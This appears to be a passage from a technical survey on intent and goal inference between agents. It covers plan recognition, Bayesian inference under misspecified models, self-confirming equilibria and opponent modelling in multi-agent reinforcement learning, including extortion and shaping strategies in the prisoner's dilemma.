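Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, showing it between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. With 10% of the actions and an exact planning program, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the problem. With 30%, it was among them in at least 93% of cases. These results are better evidence of how well the method handles gaps in the record than of how early it can recognise a goal, because a sample of a plan can include its last steps. One set of problems involved a hacker attacking servers. All the candidate goals were attacks, so the results don't show whether the method could tell a hacker from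 a harmless visitor.

An observer can also misread a good plan because its own planning is poor. In a word-building puzzle, Ramírez and Geffner tested a fast planning program that stops at the first solution it finds. It never ranked the true goal first with 10% of the actions visible, and did so only 73% of the time with all of them visible. An exact planning program was right every time but took up to 40 times as long.

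### Inverse planning and human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a similar method, inverse planning, in 2009. According to *Active Goal Recognition* (2019), the method covers settings where actions have uncertain results. For each possible goal, the observer calculates the value of every action in every situation, then applies the noisy-rationality formula and Bayes' rule as before. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this requires a complete table of values for each goal and a complete record of the agent's actions.

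Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, write that the predictions of models in this family correspond closely to human judgements, but they also found cases where the match is poor. They showed eight people ten paths through a maze of doors, keys and gems, and asked which gem the agent wanted. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. The correlation between people's answers and those of a noisy-rationality model was only 0.51. In one case the agent picked up a key, then turned back for another, and people quickly changed their minds about its goal. The model's inference didn't shift as quickly, because the model treats any step, including the steps back, as a possible mistake.

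### Committing too early

An observer with a reasonable posterior can still go wrong by acting as if the most likely goal were certain. The game-playing agents of Raileanu and colleagues infer another player's goal by imagining themselves in its place. They treat the most likely goal as certain after every move, because the part of the agent that chooses actions receives only the single best guess. The guess became correct and stayed correct in roughly 60% to 80% of games played. In two of the three types of game, a correct guess had usually settled within five steps. It took longer in the third, where one player had to hold open the right one of five doors for the other. Raileanu and colleagues cite this delay as part of the reason their method was only slightly better than a simpler one in that game.

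Discarding unlikely goals to save computation is riskier, because the observer may be unable to reconsider them later. Many systems track a limited number of guesses, drawn at random in proportion to their probability. Suppose A starts with a 50% prior and keeps 20 guesses. After B's second move to the right, the charger has a probability of 3.5%, so there is a 49% chance that none of the 20 guesses is the charger. If none is, and B then turns round and heads for the charger, A has no harmless explanation left.

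Detours cause a different problem. Suppose a barrier that is missing from A's map cuts off the left side of the workshop, so B can reach the charger only by going round to the right. After B moves right twice, A's probability for the rack rises from a prior of 5% to 59%. If A had also seen B step left, meet the barrier and come back, most people would take that as a sign that B wanted the charger. Ramírez and Geffner's formula instead raises the probability of the rack to 72%, because it assumes that B knows the same map as A and so counts the attempt as two wasted moves whichever goal B has.

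Missing some of an agent's moves can cause less error than missing a fact about the surroundings. If A had not seen B's first three moves, the formula would still give 59%, because the planning program fills in the missing moves. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) describes a 2016 extension of the method that also allows for false observations, but A would not learn about the barrier from either version.

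### Agents that plan only part of the way

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the mistakes into the planning instead of the individual moves. Their model agent works as follows:

1. It searches for a plan towards its goal, but only until it has used up a randomly chosen search budget.
2. It follows the partial plan to the most promising place it found.
3. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it searches again from where it is.

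Such an agent can walk past a key it will need and come back for it later, or use its only key on the wrong door and never reach its goal. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends the plans as it sees new actions and gives more weight to guesses that predicted them. On the maze paths, its answers had a correlation of 0.89 with people's.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with two versions of the noisy-rationality model. The ordinary version often could not finish its calculations on the larger problems. The other was given the test paths in advance and concentrated its calculations on them, but an observer would not have those paths in practice. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the path.

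| Task and number of goals | Partial-planning model | Ordinary baseline | Baseline with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems, 3 | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Word-building, 5 | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Server attacks, 20 | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

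After a quarter of the path, the partial-planning model beat the better-informed baseline in three of the four tasks, but by three quarters it was behind in all four. Its accuracy in the maze did not improve, as one would expect if it sometimes dropped the true goal early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built in a step that brings back discarded goals when the agent gets close to them, but they switched it off for these tests.

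The comparison also somewhat favoured their model, because they used it to generate the inefficient paths. On paths made by five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word puzzle. In all these tests, the true goal was on the observer's list. The next section covers cases where it isn't.

### Waiting for enough evidence

An observer can avoid early commitment by deciding in advance how much evidence it needs. In sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the observer updates the evidence ratio after every observation and stops only when the ratio passes one of two bounds. If f is the false alarm rate it will accept and m the miss rate, it treats the other agent as hostile when

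$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{hostile})}{P(O \mid \text{benign})} \ge \frac{1-m}{f}$$

and as benign when the ratio falls to m/(1 − f) or below. Between the bounds, it keeps watching.

In the deleted-file example, a deletion multiplies the ratio by 12 and an uneventful interaction multiplies it by 0.42. If A accepts 1% false alarms and 5% misses, the bounds are 95 and about 0.05. A responds after two deletions in a row, which raise the ratio to 144. Four uneventful interactions in a row lower it to 0.03, and A dismisses the suspicion. Mixed records take longer, but the average test lasts about five interactions.

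When A met 10,000 strangers once each and retaliated after any deletion, it made 475 false alarms and 200 misses. With the sequential test, it made about 46 false alarms and 15 misses, but a hostile stranger deleted 2.7 files on average before A decided whether it was hostile.

The test's accuracy also depends on how often A assumes accidents happen. If A again believes that benign agents delete files in 1% of interactions when the real figure is 5%, it gives each deletion too much weight as evidence. Its false alarm rate then rises from 0.5% to about 3.5%, even though it waits for more evidence.

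In the workshop, waiting helps even less, because the evidence ratio passes 95 only on B's sixth move, when B is already at the rack. A threshold below 95 would let A respond sooner, but three of B's moves fit both goals equally well and so provide no evidence at any threshold. To find out sooner, A would have to do something that reveals B's goal, such as moving the charger.

### Opponents in the fog

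Game-playing agents can also learn to predict a rival's goal from experience. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested when this is worth doing. Two players competed for food on an 11-by-11 grid, each seeing only a few cells around itself. A separate predictor gave one version of the learner a map of where its opponent was probably heading, while another version played without the map.

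On a map with seven widely spaced pieces of food, evenly matched players should get 3.5 each. In the training set-up where both versions learned reliably, the predictions helped the learner collect 0.64 more pieces in thick fog and 0.41 more in thin fog against the opponent it had trained with. Against an unfamiliar opponent that also foraged, the gains were 0.31 in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog, though the thick-fog gain varied a lot between runs. On a map with plenty of food close together, the predictions helped little once both versions had learned to play well, because a player that lost one piece could easily get another.

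The predictions made almost no difference against an opponent that followed the learner around to deny it food. Petran and Edelkamp argue that such an opponent's goal is the learner itself, so predicting that goal adds nothing to what the learner already knows. This doesn't seem to fully explain the result, since the learner can know its own position without knowing that it is being followed. The predictor was also trained only on foragers, so it may never have learned to recognise pursuit.

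Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the predictions after training. In thick fog, against the familiar opponent, the learner's score fell from 3.33 to 2.23, about half a piece below the version that had never had predictions. Some of this drop may have occurred because the blank map was an unfamiliar input. In a harder training set-up, much of the advantage remained without the predictions, and the predictor helped mainly by making training more stable. Each set-up had only three training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

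An agent's performance also depends on what it tries to predict. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared the four predictors in their system one at a time, and each did poorly in at least one game. Predicting what the opponent could see worked best in simple poker, where this includes the opponent's hidden card. Predicting the opponent's next action was generally weak but did well in football. In a chase game where the prey could see only nearby predators, an earlier method that predicts future states of the game did worse in one setting than using no opponent model. The researchers attribute this to its reliance on reconstructing the whole scene, most of which the prey couldn't see.

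In the chase game and in a foraging game, the most useful predictor was the one for the agent's own future rewards. Predicting them makes sense if the aim is to score points, but it is a poor way to define intent, because the predicted loss is the same whether an opponent is about to make the agent lose a point by accident or on purpose.

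## What happens when the true explanation is not among those considered?

An agent whose hypothesis space excludes the true explanation will usually come to believe the wrong explanation that best fits its observations, and more evidence tends to make it more certain. This follows from Bayes' rule, so it happens even if the agent observes everything correctly and calculates without error.

If the hypothesis space includes the truth, the posterior normally converges on it. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that even if the truth is excluded, the posterior still narrows to a limited set of hypotheses under certain conditions. Later work describes this set as the hypotheses closest to the truth by a particular measure of distance.

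### The clumsy agent

In the deleted-file example, A expected a deletion in 5% of interactions with a benign agent and 60% with a hostile one. Suppose that B is benign but clumsy, and deletes a file by accident in 30%. A typical run of 40 interactions then contains 12 deletions, and A's odds that B is hostile become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \left(\frac{0.60}{0.05}\right)^{12} \times \left(\frac{0.40}{0.95}\right)^{28} \approx 14$$

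A started with a 5% suspicion and is now 93% sure that B is hostile.

Neither explanation fits. The benign type should have deleted about 2 files and the hostile type about 24. B's 12 deletions are actually nearer to 2 than to 24, so it may seem odd that "hostile" wins. The reason is that Bayes' rule measures distance by how badly a hypothesis predicts what happens, and it heavily penalises a hypothesis that calls an event rare when the event is common. This distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, and $q_\theta(y)$ is its probability under hypothesis θ, then

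$$K(\theta) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{q_\theta(y)}$$

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) shows why this distance determines which of two hypotheses the evidence comes to favor. After t observations, the evidence favors the closer one by a factor of roughly e^(td), where d is the difference between their distances. Here d is 0.14, so A's odds that B is hostile grow by about 15% per interaction on average. They pass even after about 21 interactions and reach about 63,000 to 1 after 100.

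The table shows what changes if A moves 1 percentage point of prior probability from the benign type to a clumsy type with the right accident rate.

| Explanation | Deletions expected in 40 interactions | Distance from B's behaviour | Posterior without "clumsy" | Posterior with "clumsy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, 5% | 2 | 0.324 | 7% | 0.02% |
| Hostile, 60% | 24 | 0.184 | 93% | 0.3% |
| Clumsy, 30% | 12 | 0 | – | 99.7% |

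"Clumsy" started out five times less likely than "hostile" and is now about 300 times more likely. But a hostile B that limited itself to deleting files in 30% of interactions would also be judged clumsy, so the longer list of explanations also makes it easier for hostile agents to avoid detection.

With the original two types, A's eventual conclusion depends on whether B's accident rate is above or below about 26%. If two benign agents have rates of 25% and 27%, A will eventually become certain that the first is benign and the second is hostile, although they behave almost identically. For an agent exactly on the dividing line, both explanations are equally close to its actual behavior, and A's belief keeps swinging between them. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles, and in *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) he gave conditions under which it settles on a single hypothesis.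 Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much more flexible models.

Luck also matters when the record is short. If B had deleted 10 files instead of 12 in the 40 interactions, A's suspicion would have dropped to 2%, and with 14 deletions it would have been 99.99%. The number of deletions often varies this much by chance for an agent with a 30% accident rate, so two accidents more or fewer can make A extremely confident in either direction.

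### Distrust that prevents its own correction

Even when A's hypotheses include the true explanation, A can stay wrong if its beliefs determine what it observes. Suppose A permanently blocks any agent that it considers more than 30% likely to be hostile. If a stranger deletes a file at their first meeting, A's estimate rises to 39%, so A blocks it. Three quiet interactions would have brought the estimate back below 5%, but A no longer interacts with the stranger. A therefore permanently blocks at least 5% of benign strangers and never learns that they were benign.

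Players with wrong beliefs about each other can settle into what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) requires only that it be a best reply to what the player believes the others do. These beliefs must be correct about situations that arise in play but can be wrong about situations that never arise, so no player sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, however long the game continues.

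The two kinds of equilibrium sometimes lead to the same behaviour, but it is hard to say exactly when. Fudenberg and Levine published a theorem with conditions meant to guarantee this, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved it with a counterexample.

People can get stuck in the same way. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, showed participants short videos of other people and asked them whether they would trust each person in a game for money. Some participants learned after every decision whether the person was trustworthy. Others learned this only when they had chosen to trust, and a third group received no feedback. Participants underestimated how trustworthy the people in the videos were, even when they could earn money for accurate estimates. Those who received feedback after every decision were less pessimistic than the others.

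In *The Trust Gap*, the psychologist Jeremy Dean describes an experiment in which 120 participants watched 56 videos of people and each had €7.50 to keep or hand over. Participants thought 52% of the people in the videos would share the winnings, but 80% would. Full feedback raised the estimate to 71%.

This supports the idea that one-sided feedback sustains distrust, but it doesn't show that such feedback caused the distrust, because people who received no feedback were pessimistic too. Participants' pessimism may have come from earlier experience of the same kind, or from something else. One suggestion, reported in Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, is that people underestimate others to avoid harmful mistakes.

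People also trust more than their own estimates justify. In *Trust versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe an earlier study in which participants put the chance that a partner would repay them at 45%, but wanted at least a 62% chance of winning before they would risk the money in a lottery. Only 30% had estimates high enough to justify trusting, yet 64% trusted, and 79% of partners repaid. Dunning and colleagues argue that people feel they ought to trust, partly because refusing would insult the other person's character.

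A useful side effect of this norm is that people keep collecting evidence about strangers they doubt. A calculating agent has to do that deliberately. A could give a blocked agent access to copies of its files, since losing them would do little harm. Five trials without incident would reduce A's suspicion from 39% to under 1%, provided that a hostile agent would not recognise the copies and behave well because of it. With the clumsy B, however, more trials would only make A more certain that B was hostile, because A's list has no clumsy type.

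### Actions that shape the evidence

Esponda and Pouzo combine Berk's result with the idea that an agent's choices affect what it learns. In what they call a Berk-Nash equilibrium, two things are true of every player:

1. Its strategy is the best one given its beliefs.
2. It believes only in hypotheses that are closest to the truth, where the distance counts each situation according to how often the player's own actions lead to it.

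Players in a self-confirming equilibrium are right about everything they see, but in a Berk-Nash equilibrium they can be wrong even about what they see, and continued experimenting may not correct them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also show that if the players' behaviour settles down, it settles into one. Their learners update by Bayes' rule, assume that their surroundings don't change and consider only the current round's payoff.

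One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after each performance. The feedback has no effect, and the quality of each performance is pure chance. A bad performance is therefore usually followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one. The instructor doesn't allow for this and expects each performance to match the previous one, apart from noise and the effect of the feedback. To the instructor, it therefore seems that criticism helps and praise does harm.

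The instructor loses reputation by criticising good work, in proportion to how good it was. If the loss is 2 units for every standard deviation above average, the instructor in equilibrium criticises about 81% of performances, although it would be best to criticise half. Experience cannot correct this, because each round of criticism produces more of the same misleading evidence.

An agent that retaliates can make the same mistake. If B is benign but deletes files by accident in 5% of interactions, then 95% of its deletions will be followed by an interaction without one, whatever A does. If A expects B to keep deleting files unless punished, and punishes every deletion, it will conclude that punishment works and take this as confirmation that B meant harm.

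A misspecified model can also prevent an agent from settling on one course of action. Esponda and Pouzo describe a monopolist who can sell 34 units at a price of 2 or 2 units at a price of 10, but who considers only demand curves that don't quite fit these figures. Whichever price the monopolist keeps charging, the best-fitting curve makes the other look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 once in every 36 rounds, earning 20 instead of 68 in those rounds. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that such a learner's actions sometimes never converge. An agent with a misspecified opponent model could similarly keep switching between trusting and punishing a partner whose behaviour never changes.

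But a wrong model doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker believes that all income is taxed at the same rate, when the true rate rises with income. A worker who estimates the extra tax due on extra income still chooses the right amount of work, because the estimate is correct at the income the worker chooses. One who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on extra income works too much. For misattributed intent, the comparable question is whether the error changes which action looks best.

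### Can the list be long enough?

An agent satisfies the condition in Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem if its beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the other agent's actual strategy some positive probability, however small. The 1% that A gave to "clumsy" was enough. Including the true strategy is easy in an example with three accident rates, but much harder when the other agent can follow any of an enormous number of strategies.

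*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows how Bayesian Best Response, a successful type of opponent model, can fail even against an opponent that never changes its strategy. The method draws a small sample of possible strategies before play begins, then updates their probabilities and predicts a weighted average of them.

In one of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. The sample contains three strategies, and an equal mixture of them would match the opponent exactly. The method doesn't find this mixture, because Bayes' rule concentrates probability on the single strategy that best explains the record. That strategy plays rock 20% of the time and the other two moves 40% each. After about 215 typical rounds, the method assigns it a 99% probability. The method therefore plays scissors every time,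 for a predicted gain of 0.2 points a round, but on average gains nothing. The mistake does no harm against this opponent, but one that adapted could easily beat a player that always chose scissors.

Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the one that best explains the observations, taking the prior into account. He tested both approaches in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against 100 randomly generated opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, the new method was earning $0.573 a hand, compared with $0.557 for Bayesian Best Response with ten sampled strategies. A player that knew the opponent's strategy would have earned $0.576. Bayesian Best Response used a model that was wrong in principle, but this cost it only about 3% of the possible winnings.

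The new method is sure to find the opponent's strategy only if the player keeps making moves that reveal it, and the best reply to the current model may not do so. For example, poker players don't show their cards when they fold, so a strategy that often makes the opponent fold also hides how the opponent plays different cards.

A more basic limit arises when the other agent, B, can model A. Suppose A is a computer program that forecasts which of two moves B will make next. B contains a copy of A's program. Before each move, B runs the copy on everything that has happened so far and makes the move to which A assigns the lower probability, so A never gives more than 50% to the move B makes. But B's choices involve no randomness, so if A had given B's program any positive prior probability, A's forecasts would have approached 100% as evidence accumulated. B's program therefore can't be in A's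 hypothesis space, whatever that space contains.

A could avoid this if it had so much more computing power than B that B could not run the copy, but two agents can't both have that advantage over each other. The problem can also arise when B isn't designed to defeat A. If A and B each update their beliefs over a list of fixed strategies, neither list contains the other agent's actual behaviour, which is to learn. If A adds "a learner with B's list" to its own list, A becomes a different learner, and B may then need to add an entry for that learner.

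An extremely flexible hypothesis space can also cause problems. Esponda and Pouzo restrict their players to models with a finite number of parameters. They note that with infinitely many parameters, Bayesian updating may fail to reach the truth from most priors, even when the truth is among the hypotheses.

Another approach is to train an agent against many kinds of partner instead of writing a list. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues did this with a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Nobody told them which partner they faced, so they had to work it out from its moves. They learned to adapt to a partner within a single game and ended up cooperating with one another, whereas agents that trained only against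 another learner ended up defecting.

Agents that received a description of their partner at the start also ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism they credit to Meulemans and colleagues (2025). An agent that adapts to its partner is open to extortion, because the partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Agents that already knew their partner's identity didn't need to adapt in response to its moves, so this pressure never developed. The result shows that varied training can teach an agent to recognise partners, but not that the cooperation came from judging their motives correctly. The fixed strategies were also fairly simple, each responding only to the previous round.

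### Checking whether any explanation fits

If A can't be sure that its list includes the right explanation, it can still check for signs that the right one is missing. The separate tests that Albrecht and Stone recommend measure how surprising the record would be if a given explanation were true.

The record shows 12 deletions in 40 interactions. A hostile agent with a 60% deletion rate would delete 12 files or fewer in about one of every 8,000 such records, and a benign agent with a 5% rate would delete 12 or more in about one of every 2.7 million. Neither explanation fits, so A's 93% posterior for hostility means only that hostility fits less badly.

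A could also have used the test to detect the problem earlier. After 20 interactions with 6 deletions, A would have considered hostility 46% likely. The probability of a record at least this far from what the explanation predicts was already only 0.6% for the hostile type and 0.03% for the benign type. If A rejects any explanation for which this probability is below 1%, it would have rejected both before its suspicion of hostility reached 50%.

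An agent that repeats such a test after every interaction will eventually reject a true explanation by chance, unless it requires stronger evidence before rejecting. A test can also miss a pattern it doesn't measure. If all 12 deleted files had been A's most valuable ones, a test of the number of deletions would still accept "clumsy", while a test of which files B deleted would reject it.

A can also prepare for an unknown explanation without guessing B's accident rate. Suppose it gives a 1% prior to an "other" type whose deletion rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. After the 40 interactions, "other" is about 56 times as probable as "hostile", and the probability of hostility is only 2%. "Other" means only that B deletes files at a rate that neither original type predicted, so this result doesn't prove that B is benign. An agent that deletes a file in 30% of interactions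 is a problem whatever its motives, and A could sensibly back up its files and restrict B's access without accusing B of anything.

### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

An observer that infers goals from movements can also infer the rationality parameter β along with the goal, rather than fixing it in advance. If the agent keeps acting in ways that none of the candidate goals explains well, the observer assigns more probability to low values of β. It then predicts less precisely and draws weaker conclusions from each move.

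In the workshop example, B turned back from a barrier missing from A's map, and A ended up 72% sure that B was heading for the parts rack. Now suppose that instead of fixing β at 1, A assigns a 10% prior probability to β being 0.1. The detour is unlikely under either goal if β is 1, so the probability that β is 0.1 rises to 83%. The probability that B is heading for the rack falls to 18%.

A still hasn't discovered the barrier. A low β may mean that B plans badly, that A's map is wrong, or that B has a goal A hasn't considered. Lower confidence is appropriate in each case, and A doesn't need to know which is true.

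But A also becomes slower to recognise a real threat. When B goes straight to the rack, the more cautious model gives only a 41% probability that the rack was its goal, instead of 91%, because it also allows for the possibility that B is wandering towards the charger. If the parts are valuable, A would have to start protecting them at a much lower probability than before.

An agent can also limit the damage by choosing a more robust response to its model. Ganzfried points out that the best reply to an opponent model may do badly if the opponent's real strategy is very different. For games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, he mentions methods that give up some expected winnings to limit how badly any opponent could exploit the agent, even if its model is wrong.

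## Why is an agent that is still learning mistaken for one that has turned hostile?

A learning agent can look hostile to an observer that expects its behaviour to stay the same. To improve, the agent has to try actions before it knows whether they are good, and it changes its strategy as it sees the results. An observer that assumes a fixed strategy can explain a harmful new action only as an accident or as a sign that the agent was never friendly.

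An environment is stationary if the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of each result. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) write in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that reinforcement learning algorithms typically assume this. The assumption fails when two learners share an environment, because each is part of the other's surroundings and changes as it learns. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that whenever one agent adapts, the best response to it may change too. Albrecht and Stone write that early opponent models assumed fixed behaviour because tracking changes made the problem much harder. More methods now allow for change, but they differ in what kind of change they assume.

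### A partner that explores

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. B is a learner that normally cooperates, but in a random 10% of rounds it defects to find out what happens. B cooperates for seven rounds, then defects in round 8. How A interprets the defection depends on A's method.

If A plays grim trigger, it cooperates until B first defects and then defects forever, so B's experiment ends cooperation for good. From then on, B gets 0 points when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. B therefore learns to defect, which makes A's belief that B is hostile look correct.

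If A is a frequency counter, it now estimates that B cooperates 88% of the time (7 rounds out of 8). Textbook fictitious play would defect anyway, because defecting scores more against any fixed mixture of moves. But if A instead cooperates as long as B has cooperated in at least 75% of rounds, it keeps cooperating after round 8. If B had first defected in round 1, 2 or 3, the estimate would have fallen below 75% and A would have retaliated. Even if B's chance of defecting is a steady 10% per round, there is a 27% chance that it defects in the first three rounds, and learners often explore most at the start.

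If A is a change detector, it compares B's recent moves with B's established behaviour. Suppose it raises an alarm when B defects in at least 3 of the last 10 rounds. A single defection doesn't trigger the alarm, so A keeps cooperating. After an alarm, A discards its model of B and starts learning a new one. If A explores to learn the new model, B will see unexplained defections and may make the same mistake about A.

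| A's method | Next move after round 8 | Chance of retaliating against the explorer within 100 rounds | Defections before A responds if B turns hostile after round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defects, permanently | Almost 100% | 1 |
| Frequency counter | Cooperates | 33% | About 21 |
| Change detector | Cooperates | 75% | 3 at most |

The frequency counter is the most tolerant of exploration but the slowest to detect a real change, because B's 90 or so earlier acts of cooperation still count in full. The detector responds quickly to a real change but often raises a false alarm, because random defections sometimes come close together. Raising its limit from 3 defections to 5 cuts the chance of a false alarm from 75% to about 5%, while A tolerates at most two more defections after a real change than it did under the lower limit.

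### Forgetting old data

The simplest way to allow for change is to discard old observations. A frequency counter that used only the last ten rounds would retaliate after the third defection, as the detector does, but its estimate of the opponent's hostility would fall as those defections dropped out of the ten-round window.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe WoLF-PHC, a forgetting method that adjusts how fast it learns to keep up with its partner. Its designers meant it to settle on a fixed strategy when both players use it, but it loses that guarantee against a partner that behaves differently.

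An agent that forgets treats any recent run of harm as betrayal, whatever caused it. It also loses information that could have explained the harm. If B explores heavily whenever it starts a new task and then explores less, A will mistake the exploration for betrayal the fifth time as it did the first.

Keeping all the old data can work surprisingly well. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases a language-model negotiator on a randomised form of fictitious play, which treats the opponent as if it never changed. In simple games, this method's average score eventually comes close to that of the best single strategy in hindsight, even if the opponent changes. But the comparison takes the opponent's moves as given, ignoring how it would have responded to different treatment. An agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma passes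 this test perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't show whether the agent destroyed a partnership.

### Detecting a switch between known strategies

In Bayesian policy reuse, A has a library of strategies that B might be using and a prepared response to each. A tracks the probability that B is using each strategy, and changes its response when a different strategy becomes the most likely.

Suppose the library contains a cooperator that defects by mistake in 1% of rounds and an aggressor that defects in 90%. A also assumes a 1% chance each round that B switches from cooperator to aggressor. After a long run of cooperation, a single defection raises the probability that B has switched to about 50%, and another in the next round raises it to 99%. If the cooperator instead defects in 10% of rounds because it explores, the same two defections raise the probability to 9% and then 51%.

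This kind of agent defines betrayal as a switch to one of the hostile strategies in its library. The method doesn't account for gradual learning, in which B may pass through many strategies that the library doesn't contain. A then matches each stage to the closest strategy in the library, even if the fit is poor, and that strategy may be a hostile one.

Later versions remove some of these limits. BPR+ can add newly learned strategies to its library. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) points out that BPR+ relies on rewards to detect a switch, and proposes using only the opponent's observed actions. That should help avoid misattributed intent, since A's rewards can fall for reasons unrelated to B. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) adds theory of mind, so that A can deal with a partner that is also choosing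 responses to A. This matters because A's own behaviour may have caused the switch. The method works only in two-player games.

### Modelling how the other agent learns

An observer can also model how its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early method for doing this. LOLA assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which repeatedly makes small changes to its strategy in whatever direction would raise its own score if the other player's strategy stayed the same.

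Let θ_A and θ_B be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and let V_A and V_B be their expected total scores. An ordinary learner tries to increase V_A(θ_A, θ_B). A LOLA agent tries to increase the score it would get after B's next learning step:

$$V_A(\theta_A,\ \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B), \qquad \Delta\theta_B = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B} V_B(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which B's score rises fastest. Since that direction depends on θ_A, A can choose its strategy partly to influence what B learns.

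A LOLA agent does not represent betrayal. If B starts to defect more often, then under A's model, defecting currently brings B more reward, and A can change this by making cooperation more rewarding. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

But LOLA's assumption is false when its partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other's learning without having to adapt to the other's influence. An agent with a hidden plan doesn't fit the assumption either, since it may accept a lower score now to do harm later.

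*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the partner's learning rule. An agent plays a series of games against a partner that updates its strategy after each one. The agent remembers the whole series and learns to maximise its total score, so it can find out by trial and error how its behaviour in one game affects the partner's in the next. The agent isn't told whether the partner is a naive learner or another learning-aware agent.

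Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. When two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other, but those that trained in a group that included naive learners learned to cooperate with one another while still extorting the naive learners.

Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain when LOLA succeeds. LOLA agents that look only a few learning steps ahead cooperate with each other. If they look many steps ahead, each tries to extort the other, and both score poorly.

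### Shaping that looks like coercion

Shaping means choosing actions for their effect on a partner's learning. It often involves withholding cooperation, so the partner may see it as coercion, and is sometimes right.

William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in 2012. With the payoffs used here, one such strategy has A cooperate with these probabilities:

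| Previous round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 85% |
| Only B defected | 50% |
| Only A defected | 27% |
| Both defected | 0% |

B's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it an average of 1.9 points a round while A earns 3.7. If B always defects, both soon earn only 1 point a round, so a learner that maximizes only its own score will cooperate even though A earns more.

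After a round of mutual cooperation, the extorter defects 15% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 10% of a partner that is exploring. The two differ more in the round after they defect against a cooperator, when the explorer in the earlier example defects again only 10% of the time and the extorter 73%. An observer that tracks what its partner does after a successful defection can therefore tell them apart sooner than one that only counts defections.

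Shaping can also leave the other agent better off. Meulemans and colleagues tested their agents in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. The arrangement was unfair, but the naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

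The results were less ambiguous in the prisoner's dilemma. The learning-aware agents first taught naive partners to defect less, then defected towards the end of the series to take advantage of their cooperation, so a partner that interpreted the late defections as exploitation would have been right.

### Inferring a partner's strategy during the game

The 2026 experiment by Weis and colleagues showed that agents can learn to shape each other without any special method for it. The agents adapt during a game while the numbers that define their neural networks stay the same. This is called in-context learning, and language models also do it when they use information from earlier in a conversation.

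To test whether mutual extortion explains the agents' cooperation, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent only against randomly generated fixed strategies. It learned to work out how its partner was playing and switch to the best response during the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
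3. They trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and further training reinforced the change.

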